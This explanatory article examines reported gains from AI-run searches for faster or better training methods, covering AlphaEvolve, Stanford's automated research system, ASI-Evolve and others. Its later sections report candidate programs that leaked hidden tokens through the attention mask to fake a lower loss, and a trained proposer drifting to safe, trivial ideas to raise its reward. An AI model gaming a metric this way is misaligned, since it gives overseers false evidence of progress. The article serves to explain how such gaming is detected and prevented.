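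Engineers usually choose block sizes with either an autotuner or a heuristic. An autotuner times many block sizes for each matrix shape, but it has to run again whenever a researcher changes the shape, which interrupts their work. A heuristic is a short function that takes the shape and returns three block dimensions. It works immediately for any shape, but writing a good one takes deep knowledge of the kernel and the chip.

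Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write heuristics for one important kernel in Gemini's training. They collected realistic matrix shapes from the kernel's users and split them in half. During the search, AlphaEvolve proposed heuristics, and the evaluator scored each one by the kernel's running time on real TPUs, using shapes from the first half. They used the second half to test whether the winning heuristic also worked on shapes not used in the search.

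The winning heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the one Google's experts had written. Novikov and colleagues do not say whether this average covers only the held-out shapes. This probably matters less here than it did for the reinforcement-learning programs, because timing a kernel takes little compute and engineers can repeat it until the noise averages out. However, the shapes used in the search and the held-out shapes came from the same users at the same time, so the test gives little evidence of how the new heuristic would perform on a new chip or a very different model.

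The comparison also leaves out the autotuner. For any one shape, an autotuner that tries enough block sizes should match or beat a heuristic, so it could presumably have achieved much of the 23% speedup. The heuristic's advantage is that researchers don't have to wait for tuning.

AlphaEvolve also saved engineering time, though Google's accounts differ on how much. According to the white paper, the search took days instead of "several months of dedicated engineering effort". When Novikov and colleagues announced the system in May 2025, they compared this with weeks of expert work.

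### From 23% to 1%

A faster kernel saves time only during the part of training in which the kernel runs. If the kernel takes up a fraction f of the training time and becomes s times as fast, the saving is

f · (1 − 1/s)

A speedup of s = 1.23 cuts the kernel's running time by 18.7%. This saves 1% of the total only if f, the kernel's share of the total, is about 5.3%. If Google instead means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, f is about 4.3%. Because the 1% is rounded, the true share could be from about 3% to 8%.

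This share also limits how much time further work on the kernel could save. If the share is 5.3%, a kernel twice as fast as the original would save 2.7% of training time, one ten times as fast would save 4.8%, and no speedup could save more than 5.3%. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training a language model, so this kernel probably handles only some of Gemini's matrix multiplications.

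The calculation assumes that every second saved in the kernel shortens training by a second. In large training runs, however, chips often calculate while they exchange data with other chips. If a chip finishes calculating early and has to wait for data, the faster kernel saves no time at that point, so the kernel's share could be larger than 5.3%.

A 1% saving is still worth having at this scale. It would shorten a 100-day training run by a day, and every later run that uses the kernel would save time too. Google has put the heuristic into production. But Novikov and colleagues describe the 1% only as a "corresponding" reduction, so it is unclear whether they timed whole training runs or calculated the figure from the kernel's share of training time.

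### Does the model still learn the same thing?

The heuristic controls only the block sizes, so it doesn't change the kernel's mathematics. A bad heuristic would slow training, or might require more memory than the chip has, but it could not change what the model learns.

The exception is rounding. Block sizes determine which products the chip adds together first, and that order can change the rounded result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller.

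Over thousands of updates, these differences can grow until two runs end with different parameters, as runs with different random seeds do. But there is no reason to expect the differences to change the implicit bias of training.

When a search edits the calculation itself, someone has to check that the new code gives the same results, usually by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and requiring the outputs to agree within a small tolerance. Novikov and colleagues did this with randomized inputs when AlphaEvolve edited the code for attention, the part of a language model in which each token draws on information from other tokens. Random inputs can miss rare failures, such as a number overflowing at extreme values, which may be what broke DiscoPOP's training at high β. Human experts therefore also confirmed that the final attention code was correct for all possible inputs.

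The tolerance matters most when a search can also change the precision of the numbers, since storing fewer digits easily gains speed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve to write mixed-precision kernels for its Frontier supercomputer. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the laboratory's system tested every proposed kernel against rules for numerical accuracy. A search will exploit whatever such rules allow, and some apparent speedups turn out to be faulty.

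### The other gains at Google

Google announced several other results together with the 1%, but none of them directly concerns the training of Gemini.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain | Basis for the figure | Part of training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block sizes in one kernel | kernel 23% faster | timings on TPUs | yes |
| The same block sizes | 1% less Gemini training time | in production, method not given | yes |
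| Attention kernel | up to 32.5% faster | benchmark on GPUs | no |
| Steps before and after attention | 15% faster | benchmark on GPUs | no |
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | measured across Google's machines | indirectly |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | no figure | correctness check by chip designers | indirectly |

The attention speedup applies to running a trained model, not to training one. Novikov and colleagues optimized the code for a model that was already answering requests at scale on GPUs. AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code, which engineers rarely touch because its format is meant for debugging. The technology site The Decoder describes the 32.5% speedup as a benchmark result, and the white paper, which gives the figure as 32%, does not mention deploying the optimized code.

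The scheduling result has the best evidence. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns each job to a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. A machine that runs out of one may still have plenty of the other, which then sits unused. AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Google was already using to rank machines and arrived at this score:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free gets a score of −3. One with 4 cores and 80 GB free gets −5.8, because the job would take half of its cores but only a tenth of its memory. Borg gives priority to the machine with the higher score, so the second machine's spare memory stays available for a job that needs it.

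Novikov and colleagues first tested the rule in a simulator, on recent workloads that the search had not used. They then introduced it across all of Google's data centres, where measurements confirmed the simulator's result. By May 2025, the rule had been in use for more than a year. Any job can use the recovered 0.7%. Some of those jobs may train models, but Google does not say how many.

AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit inside the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit, and the designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. The value of this change is the hardest to judge, because the software that turns such designs into physical circuits independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip might have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

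Google measured all of these gains itself. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, finds the efficiency gains impressive, but says that he is not an expert in these areas and that Google has published too little for him to evaluate them. He asks the AlphaEvolve team to publish how much human time its results took, how many attempts it made with different settings, and how much compute it used, for failures as well as successes.

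These gaps weaken the 1% figure less than they would weaken a claim about a new loss. If Google ran 50 searches and kept the best kernel, luck might inflate that kernel's score during the search, but it would not make the kernel faster in daily use. The gaps matter more for judging the method, because nobody outside Google can tell how many other kernels AlphaEvolve failed to improve or how much work engineers put into preparing each search.

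### What Google has reported since

Google's figures for Gemini have not changed since 2025. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) repeated the 23% and 1% figures in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* in December, when Google opened a private preview to customers. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported on the system's first year and gave no new figure for Gemini's training.

Google also reports using AlphaEvolve outside Gemini's training. It is now a regular tool in the design of TPUs, and Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, describes one of its circuits as counterintuitive yet efficient, though Google gives no figure for its efficiency. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small, fast store of data), a task that had previously taken people months. It also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%, and suggested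 compiler changes that reduced the storage software takes up by nearly 9%.

Customers make the larger claims about training. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest transformer models (the type of network behind most language models) and says this doubled the training speed and improved the model's quality. Doubling the speed halves the training time, which no change to a kernel with a 5% share of that time could do. In a statement that Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius published when the product became generally available in July 2026, Klarna's engineers attribute the gain to "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried".

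Klarna changed the model as well as the speed of its code, which makes its result potentially more valuable than Google's but also harder to verify. Because the network itself is different, Klarna could not verify the result by checking that the old and new code give the same output. The claim depends on how Klarna measured quality, which the published statement does not explain. The search tested nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, or one every five minutes on average. Unless Klarna ran a great many tests at once, most candidates must have had only short training runs, and the results of short runs do not always predict the results of long ones.

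InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports that Klarna kept the bit-exact reproducibility that financial regulation requires. This normally means that the same code gives exactly the same result each time it runs, not that the new model gives the same results as the old one.

Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery and materials research, reports a roughly fourfold speedup in both training and using networks that predict the forces between atoms. Novikov and colleagues do not describe Schrödinger's original code. The speedup would be much less surprising if nobody had optimized that code than if specialists had spent years tuning it.

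InfoQ points out that all the performance figures in the July announcement come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. Outsiders can now run their own tests, since AlphaEvolve is generally available to Google Cloud customers for use on their own code. The evaluator runs on the customer's machines, and Google's service only supplies candidates and receives their scores. Outsiders still cannot check the Gemini result, because it depends on Google's own kernel and matrix shapes.

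### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic has published a much larger speedup from a test it gives each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites, runs and times the code in a loop much like AlphaEvolve's inner routine. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

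At 52 times the original speed, a one-hour training run finishes in 69 seconds. By the same reasoning as for Gemini's kernel, at least 98% of the original running time was avoidable, so the starting code must have been very slow compared with what the hardware could do. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast, which also suggests that it could be made much faster.

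| Case | Training speed, compared with before | Starting point | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (AlphaEvolve) | 1.01 times | heuristic written by Google's experts | Google |
| Klarna (AlphaEvolve) | 2 times | its own training pipeline | Klarna |
| Schrödinger (AlphaEvolve) | about 4 times | not described | Schrödinger and Google |
| Claude Opus 4 | about 3 times | fixed test code for a small model | Anthropic |
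| Claude Mythos Preview | about 52 times | the same test code | Anthropic |

The gains in the table cannot be used to rank the systems, because the starting points differ so much. A 1% gain on code that experts have already tuned may be harder to achieve than tripling the speed of simple test code. The 52-fold result also does not mean that Claude could make Anthropic's own large training runs 52 times as fast, since engineers have presumably already fixed most of the easy inefficiencies in those runs.

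Anthropic used the same test for both Claude results, so they can be compared. The speedup grew about 17-fold in eleven months. Anthropic concludes that Claude has become superhuman at optimizing steps within a clearly defined experiment. But the human figure of 4 times shows only how far a skilled person gets in about a working day, and a team with several weeks might get far beyond that.

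## Can the search improve how language models are trained?

Searches run by language models have found recipes for training small language models that beat the baselines the searches started from. The largest gains were over poorly tuned baselines, and the best recipes mostly combine known techniques with new settings. On the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, the best human recipe was still about nine times faster than the best one from a Stanford search.

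### What GRPO computes

Two of these searches tried to improve GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models on problems with checkable answers. GRPO is a form of PPO without a critic. The model writes several answers to each problem, and an answer's advantage A depends on how its reward r compares with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group average) / (group standard deviation)

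Suppose the model writes eight answers, and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Every token in an answer shares the answer's advantage. Let q be the token's probability under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. The loss for the token is

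−min( q · A, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

where clip holds q between 0.8 and 1.2. The factor q, known as importance reweighting, corrects for the answers having come from a slightly older version of the model. Clipping works as in PPO.

Plain policy gradient, an older and simpler method, uses neither. Its loss is −A · log π(token), where π(token) is the token's current probability. Just after the model has written its answers, q is 1 for every token, so the two losses have the same slope. The slopes differ only in later updates that reuse the same answers.

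### Ideas in words, tested as experiments

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system at Stanford in which a language model proposes ideas in plain English. A model then turns each idea into changes to a training codebase. It writes ten versions in parallel, with up to two rounds of corrections for any that can't be applied. A cluster of GPUs runs the first version that can be applied.

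The system had two tasks. In post-training, it had to improve a GRPO program that trains Qwen2.5-Math, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems within a fixed time. In pre-training, it had to improve a program adapted from the nanoGPT speedrun, which trains a 124-million-parameter model on web text.

Each search ran for ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round for post-training and 80 for pre-training. The first round contained only new ideas. In the second round, half of the prompts asked for variants that combined ideas that had already beaten the baseline, and the other half asked for completely different ideas. Later rounds shifted towards asking for variants. Each pre-training idea used eight GPUs for 25 minutes, so testing all 800 took up to about 2,700 GPU-hours for each language model that ran the search.

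| | Baseline | Best found by search | Best by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training: time to reach a loss of 3.28 | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human post-training score comes from students in a Stanford graduate course, who were assigned the same task with the same time limit. The search's lead of 0.6 points over theirs is too small to count as a win, since Si and colleagues give no error bars and picked the best of hundreds of runs. The search's gain of 21.4 points over the baseline is much too large to explain by luck. But the students also gained more than 20 points, so the baseline left a lot of room for improvement.

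### The winning post-training loss was already in the code

Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the 69.4% solution in an early round. It replaced GRPO's loss with plain policy gradient and then tuned the settings. This loss still compares each answer with the group average but drops the reweighting and clipping. The baseline program already included it as an option, so the search switched to it rather than writing a new one.

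The setup may explain why the simpler loss did better. In each round, the baseline script samples eight answers to each of 128 problems and updates the model on 64 answers at a time, making 16 updates per pass through the answers. Clipping limits how far the model can move during those updates. Because the script runs only 20 rounds, larger changes per round may be worth the risk of instability. A longer run might favour clipping, and Si and colleagues claim an advantage for the simpler loss only in this setup.

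After this discovery, Sonnet's ideas used plain policy gradient and a learning rate higher than the baseline's 0.00001. The table lists some of the ideas Sonnet added.

| Addition to plain policy gradient | Learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none, only tuned settings | not given | 69.4% |
| extra reward for correct answers with more steps | 0.00003 | 65.6% |
| formulas from earlier answers in the prompt | 0.000025 | 58.0% |
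| reworded versions of the problems | 0.000034, falling to 0.000018 | 56.2% |
| reuse of good answers from earlier rounds | 0.00003 | 39.4% |
| bonus for answers unlike the others | 0.00003 | 19.2% |

Three of the five additions beat the baseline's 48.0%, but none beat the tuned settings alone. Their gains over the baseline therefore probably come from the loss and the learning rate.

The reworded problems show that a comparison with the baseline can be misleading. Sonnet's code renames variables by replacing letters throughout the text, so changing n to m also turns "Find" into "Fimd". It also keeps the old answer, so a problem about x can be rewritten in terms of a while its official answer still contains x. The method scored 8 points above the baseline even though these errors damaged some of its training data.

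Claude Opus 4.5 kept GRPO's loss and designed elaborate changes to it. One of them aims to limit changes to early tokens more tightly than changes to later ones, because early errors compound. The formula does the reverse. It replaces q with

1 + d · (2σ(q − 1) − 1)

where σ is the sigmoid and d sets how far the result can move from 1. A larger d is a looser limit, and d falls from 0.45 at the start of an answer to 0.39 at the end.

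The idea still reached 59.8%, probably because it nearly turns clipping off. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the new expression reaches 1.2 only when q is about 2, so training keeps raising a good token's probability until it has roughly doubled. The formula also makes the gradient about five times smaller, but the optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels this. Opus may therefore have found much the same improvement as Sonnet in a more complicated way, without the higher learning rate.

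### Many small changes to pre-training

Opus found the best pre-training recipe in the second-to-last or last round. During the search, the score was the loss after 25 minutes of training, and Opus lowered it from 3.255 to 3.141. The recipe makes about a dozen changes:

- It widens the network's feed-forward blocks and adds a gate to them.
- It adds connections that skip four or eight layers, with adjustable strengths that start at 0.52 and 0.31.
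- It uses separate tables of parameters for reading tokens and predicting them, where the baseline shares one.
- It raises the learning rate by 12%, shortens the warm-up and cuts weight decay (the pull on parameters towards zero) by about a third.
- It tests a running average of the model's recent parameters instead of the latest ones.

No ablation shows which of these matter. Opus also tried simpler ideas one at a time, but the published examples helped little. Giving each attention head its own strength lowered the loss to 3.239, and the others reached only 3.250 to 3.252. Most of the total gain must therefore have come from other changes or from combining many.

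Some of the gain may come from a larger model. If the baseline has the standard dimensions of GPT-2, the wider blocks and the second table increase it from 124 million parameters to about 210 million. The search rules allowed this, and the time limit restricted how much extra computation a larger model could use. But it means the recipe is better for a fixed training time, not for a fixed model.

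The timings are also hard to reconcile. On the machines used for the search, the baseline reached a loss of 3.255 in 25 minutes. On eight H100 GPUs, the speedrun's standard hardware, it took 35.9 minutes to reach 3.28, an easier target. The search may have used faster chips, which wouldn't affect the comparison between 35.9 and 19.7 minutes if both times come from the same hardware.

As of December 2025, the human record was 2.1 minutes, reached by a community that had been improving the speedrun since 2024. The search had ten rounds and was scored differently, so the comparison is uneven. Even so, the search's 45% reduction in the baseline's time looks modest next to the 94% reduction people had achieved.

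### How much was tuning?

Si and colleagues had a language model sort all the ideas into tuning ideas, which needed only changes to existing settings, and algorithmic ideas, which needed new code. A lower pre-training loss is better.

| Task | Model | Algorithmic ideas | Best tuning idea | Best algorithmic idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | GPT-5 | 95% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Post-training | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
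| Post-training | Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| Pre-training | GPT-5 | 85% | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Pre-training | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Pre-training | Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 3.147 | 3.141 |

The models clearly did more than adjust numbers, but the algorithmic and tuning ideas overlap. Opus's winning recipe counts as algorithmic, although half of it is tuning. Opus's best "tuning" idea reached 3.147, which seems unreachable by adjusting the baseline's settings alone, so it probably tuned a recipe that already contained new code. Sonnet's best pre-training recipe takes tuning furthest, lowering weight decay from 0.1170 to 0.0210 at 59.65% of the way through training. Such precise values may suit only this one model and time limit.

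Algorithmic ideas were also riskier. GPT-5's averaged a pre-training loss of 3.894, compared with 3.254 for its tuning ideas. In post-training, the average idea scored below the baseline in every group except Sonnet's tuning ideas, which averaged 48.4%.

Two of the models' ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, though the models had not looked those papers up. One was the bonus for unusual answers, which scored 19.2%. The other mixed information from the last two or three tokens into the current one before each attention layer, but its code never ran successfully. The models could evidently arrive at ideas that researchers considered worth publishing, but these tests did not confirm that either idea worked.

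### Learning from results

For pre-training, Si and colleagues also compared the search with asking GPT-5 for the same number of independent ideas. The two methods were level after 80 ideas, and the search was clearly ahead at 160 and 240. Both used the same number of training runs, but this is a single comparison with one model and covers only the first three rounds.

With more rounds, Opus kept finding better solutions on both tasks, while Sonnet and GPT-5 tended to stop improving early.

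The Stanford group also tried training the model that writes the ideas, using GRPO on Qwen3-30B, an open model. Each idea's test result was its reward, and ideas that failed to run received zero. A batch of 128 pre-training ideas occupied 1,024 GPUs at once. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in post-training and from 0.194 to 0.246 in pre-training, but the best idea in each batch showed no clear improvement.

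The way the reward treats failures can explain both results. In pre-training, the reward was 1 divided by the loss, so an idea that equalled the baseline scored 0.307. Opus's record recipe would have scored 0.318, only 0.011 more, while a crash scored 0.307 less than the baseline, a difference 27 times as large. The safest way to raise the average reward was to propose simple ideas that always ran.

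Qwen did that. At the start, 51 of its 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes: swapping one standard normalization layer for another, or averaging recent parameters. After 68 rounds of training, that number had risen to 119. Its reasoning before each idea also became much shorter, because ideas that followed long reasoning were more complex and failed more often.

The average could rise without better ideas. If every idea that ran had matched the baseline, an increase from 63% to 80% in the share of ideas that ran would account for the entire pre-training gain. Si and colleagues tried adding earlier results to the prompt, rewarding longer reasoning and penalizing repetition, but saw no clear benefit in short trials. A reward based on the best idea in a batch might suit discovery better than one based on the average.

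### Rewriting GRPO

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for a replacement for GRPO. The system starts with notes from ten papers published after GRPO. In each round, a language model reads relevant notes and past results and writes a new algorithm. The system then tests the algorithm and condenses the training logs into a short report for later rounds.

The search ran for 300 rounds. Each candidate algorithm was used to train a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, and its score combined the trained model's accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with a language model's assessment of the algorithm. Ten candidates beat GRPO. The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the promising candidates and with GRPO.

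| Algorithm | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.0 | 67.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 45.9 |
| 1 | 85.6 | 80.0 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 51.0 |
| 2 | 84.6 | 77.5 | 23.8 | 23.3 | 48.7 |
| 3 | 84.8 | 77.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| 4 | 82.4 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 82.0 | 72.5 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 45.6 |

The largest gains are on the tests with the fewest questions. AMC scores differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests the test has 40 questions, so Algorithm 1's 12.5-point lead amounts to five questions. Its lead on AIME 2024 is about three and a half questions out of 30. Xu and colleagues call three algorithms' improvements statistically significant, but they publish no error bars or repeated runs.

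Still, Algorithms 1, 2 and 3 beat GRPO on all five benchmarks in new training runs with a larger model, which is better evidence than retesting the models from the search would be. The main doubt is whether GRPO had equally good settings. In the Stanford study, a different learning rate and a simpler loss were enough to gain more than 20 points.

Xu and colleagues describe two of the successful algorithms, which they call A and B, without saying which rows of the table they correspond to. Algorithm A makes three changes:

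1. It compares each answer with every other answer in the group. The advantage is the average of tanh(r − r′), where r′ is another answer's reward and tanh is a function that squeezes large differences.
2. It uses a different clipping range depending on whether the advantage is positive or negative.
3. It randomly ignores some of the tokens with the greatest influence (a high probability multiplied by a large advantage), so that training doesn't fix on particular words.

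If each answer is simply right or wrong, the first change amounts to dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation and multiplying the result by a constant. Every nonzero difference is 1 or −1, which tanh turns into 0.76 or −0.76. In the earlier example with two correct answers out of eight, a correct answer gets 6/7 × 0.76 = 0.65 and a wrong one gets −0.22. These are 0.87 times the values from subtracting the group average, 0.75 and −0.25, and the factor is the same however many of the eight are correct. The division gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so dropping it does change training, but the pairwise comparison adds nothing more. The comparison could matter with rewards that take many values.

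Algorithm B measures rewards against percentiles of the group instead of its average and standard deviation. It also replaces the fixed clipping range with a cap on q multiplied by the size of the advantage. With a cap of 1.5, a token with an advantage of 1 could become up to 1.5 times as likely, while one with an advantage of 1.25 could become only 1.2 times as likely. Answers with extreme rewards therefore cannot move the model as far. According to Xu and colleagues, this guarantees a limit on the total update, but the formula limits each token separately, so many small changes could still add up to a large one.

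In a search of 1,773 rounds, the same system also found 105 network architectures that beat DeltaNet, a human design for processing long texts efficiently. The best one raised the average benchmark score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 51.0 to 52.0. The system also wrote rules for cleaning training text, which raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 40.2 to 44.1. The best human-prepared dataset in the comparison gave a score of 42.4.

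### A loss for dividing work between experts

Large models often use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This reduces computation, but the router may send most tokens to a handful of experts and leave the rest untrained. Engineers therefore add a second loss that penalizes uneven use of the experts. The weight of that loss is a compromise, because too much balance can stop experts from specializing.

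*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) used an evolutionary search to improve this balancing loss. Each test trained a model on 2 billion tokens. The model had 556 million parameters and 64 experts per layer, eight of them active for each token. The score combined the model's ordinary prediction loss with a measure of how unevenly the router spread the tokens. Because each test took a lot of compute, the search had only 30 turns.

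The search started from a balancing loss that several popular open models use, and added a second part. For one layer, the new loss is

64 · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ + 0.1 · s · Σ max(0, 0.001 − fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. The second part applies only to experts that receive less than 0.1% of the tokens. The factor s rises from 0.5 to 1.5 as the router concentrates on fewer experts.

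Lange and colleagues present the new part as a safety net, because the original loss can look balanced even when a few experts are almost unused. As printed, the new part is very weak. If 60 experts share the tokens equally and four receive none, the original part rises by 0.067 from its minimum of 1, while the new part adds 0.0002, about 300 times less. The fᵢ also count yes-or-no choices, so they have no slope for training to follow. Training can therefore reduce the new part only through s, by making the router less decisive across the whole layer, and cannot directly send more tokens to the underused experts.

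The researchers tested the loss by training a model with 2.7 billion parameters on nearly 30 billion tokens, using three different weights for the balancing loss. They report that it consistently outperformed the original on prediction and on seven benchmarks, and by more at higher weights. That pattern is consistent with a real effect, but the term is so small that ruling out luck would require repeated training runs.

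### Agents that keep running experiments

The loop in Karpathy's *autoresearch* is simpler than any of these. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, an AI agent changes the training script, trains for about five minutes, and keeps the change if the validation loss falls. Otherwise, it restores the previous version and tries something else.

Karpathy let an agent work for two days on *nanochat*, his code for training small chat models. According to Fortune (2026), the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, the 20 changes made training 11% faster. This gain is much smaller than the Stanford group's, but skilled people had already spent months tuning nanochat.

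In *Auto-research*, the technology blogger adlrocha describes a shorter session of ten and a half hours, which lowered the loss by 2.82%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size. Smaller batches allow more updates in five minutes, so the time limit may have favoured this change, and a longer run might need larger batches. The agent also found that one set of parameters, the value embeddings, had no regularization (a penalty that keeps parameters from growing too large). This looks like an oversight in the human code, of a kind that takes more patience than originality to find.

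The classical tuner's results in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison suggest that much of this work doesn't need a language model. But a tuner could have found the missing regularization only if someone had already made it one of the settings.

Public contests allow a more direct comparison with people. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, recommends the nanoGPT speedrun for this purpose because pre-training a language model is real AI research and the public record lets researchers compare agents' contributions with human progress over time.

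Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on the speedrun track that fixes the model, the data and the architecture. Over about 10,000 training runs, the agents were very good at searching among optimizers, tuning settings and combining methods. They struggled to produce new ideas, and needed new human records to build on to keep improving. Anthropic's Opus repeatedly stopped and would not continue on its own, while OpenAI's Codex never stopped but could spend hours on the same few settings.

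## How can a better training method be told from a lucky or cheating one?

The surest way to tell is to retest the winning method on data, random seeds and model sizes that the search never used, alongside a baseline tuned just as carefully. Some reported gains have disappeared in such tests because they were due to luck. Others came from flaws in the scoring, and still others shrank as the models grew.

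### When the noise is larger than the gain

The best of many candidates tends to look better than it is, as with DiscoPOP, and how much better depends on the noise in the scores. Patel and Patel (2026) measured that noise in *EvoRank*. Their search used a language model to improve a program that ranks hotels for users of Expedia, a travel site. The program used decision trees instead of a neural network, so each test took only 5 to 40 seconds, and they could check the winners on far more data than the search had used.

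The main score, NDCG@10, measures how close the top ten hotels are to the best possible order. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most credit for placing a booked hotel near the top. In the first set of searches, the language model could change only the training objective, which sets how strongly training pushes each hotel up or down the list.

Each candidate's score came from 1,600 user queries, which gave a 95% interval of ±0.007 to ±0.009. Removing single components from the objectives changed the score by 0.0005 to 0.008, mostly by less than 0.005. Most of the real differences between candidates were therefore too small for the search to detect.

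Scores rose steadily during the search, but on 60,000 held-out queries the winners gained only 0.0004 to 0.0014. The best one beat its own starting program by 0.0002, a difference that chance could easily explain. A random search with the same budget did as well or better, and the standard objective with tuned settings beat them all.

Noise falls with the square root of the number of queries. Raising the number from 1,600 to 6,000 halved the noise, as expected, and tripled the gain that remained on held-out data. Nothing else the researchers tried had this effect. Expert knowledge in the prompt made the search faster but didn't improve the winning candidates, and detailed diagnostics made no measurable difference.

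Cutting the noise to ±0.001 would have taken about 100,000 queries per candidate. Even then there was little difference to find, because all the objectives scored within 0.001 of each other when trained on the full dataset. With a neural network, randomness in training would add to the noise.

### Checking that there is something to find

Before the second set of searches, Patel and Patel built one candidate by hand, using published solutions to a 2013 competition on the same data. They decided to go ahead only if its improvement was at least 2.5 times the noise. If a known good idea does not stand out from the noise, good ideas found by the search probably won't either.

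The hand-built candidate added features such as how a hotel's price ranks among the hotels shown for the same query, and gained 0.013. That gain passes the check only if the noise is about ±0.005 or less, so the researchers were presumably using the larger set of queries. The check can wrongly reject a search space whose best ideas nobody has published yet.

The language model could now change the features, the models, their losses and how the program combined them. Each of three searches tested 50 candidates and cost about $10.

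| Program | Score during the search | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.4218 | 0.4222 |
| Standard method, tuned | 0.4330 | 0.4296 |
| Winner of search 1 | 0.4356 | 0.4316 |
| Winner of search 2 | 0.4359 | 0.4322 |
| Winner of search 3 | 0.4398 | 0.4352 |

Each winner kept about 70% of its gain over the starting program, and all three beat the tuned standard method. The third winner's lead was 0.0057, with a 95% interval of 0.0041 to 0.0073. It also had the highest score during the search, so the researchers could have chosen it without looking at the held-out results. Its gain in revenue, another of the search's goals, was within the noise.

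The search had some help in finding this. Its prompt included lessons from the competition's winners and the information that ranking features had helped the hand-built candidate.

### Programs that score well without doing the work

A candidate can also raise its score through a flaw in the test. In Si and colleagues' pre-training task, the model predicted each token of the validation text from the tokens before it. To save time, the code processed a whole passage at once and used a mask to hide later tokens from each prediction. Several times during early development, candidates changed the attention mechanism in ways that leaked those tokens. A model trained like this can copy part of the answer during the test, but it can't do so when writing new text because the later tokens don't exist yet.

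Even a small leak could look like a better training method. The best recipe from that search lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.141. The baseline would improve as much if a leak let it copy 3.5% of the tokens, assuming those tokens were of average difficulty.

Si and colleagues stopped the leak by doing the final validation of every run with a function that predicts one token at a time, so the model has no access to later tokens. They also fixed the evaluation settings, and for the post-training task they kept the validation code in a separate file that the automated system could not read or change.

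People make similar mistakes. While building their candidate by hand, Patel and Patel added each hotel's past booking rate as a feature. The rate included the booking that the model was supposed to predict, so the model memorized the answers and its score fell by 0.10. The standard fix is to leave that one result out of the rate, but this lowered the score by 0.13. Suppose a hotel appears ten times and gets three bookings. The rate over the other nine rows is 2/9 for a row with a booking and 3/9 for a row without one, so the lower rate reveals the booking. Patel and Patel fixed this by calculating each rate from a separate group of queries.

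The best-known faulty result comes from Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write GPU kernels. In February 2025, the company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. Outsiders who tested them could not confirm this, and one user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found an error in the code and pointed out that Sakana's two benchmark runs had given wildly different results.

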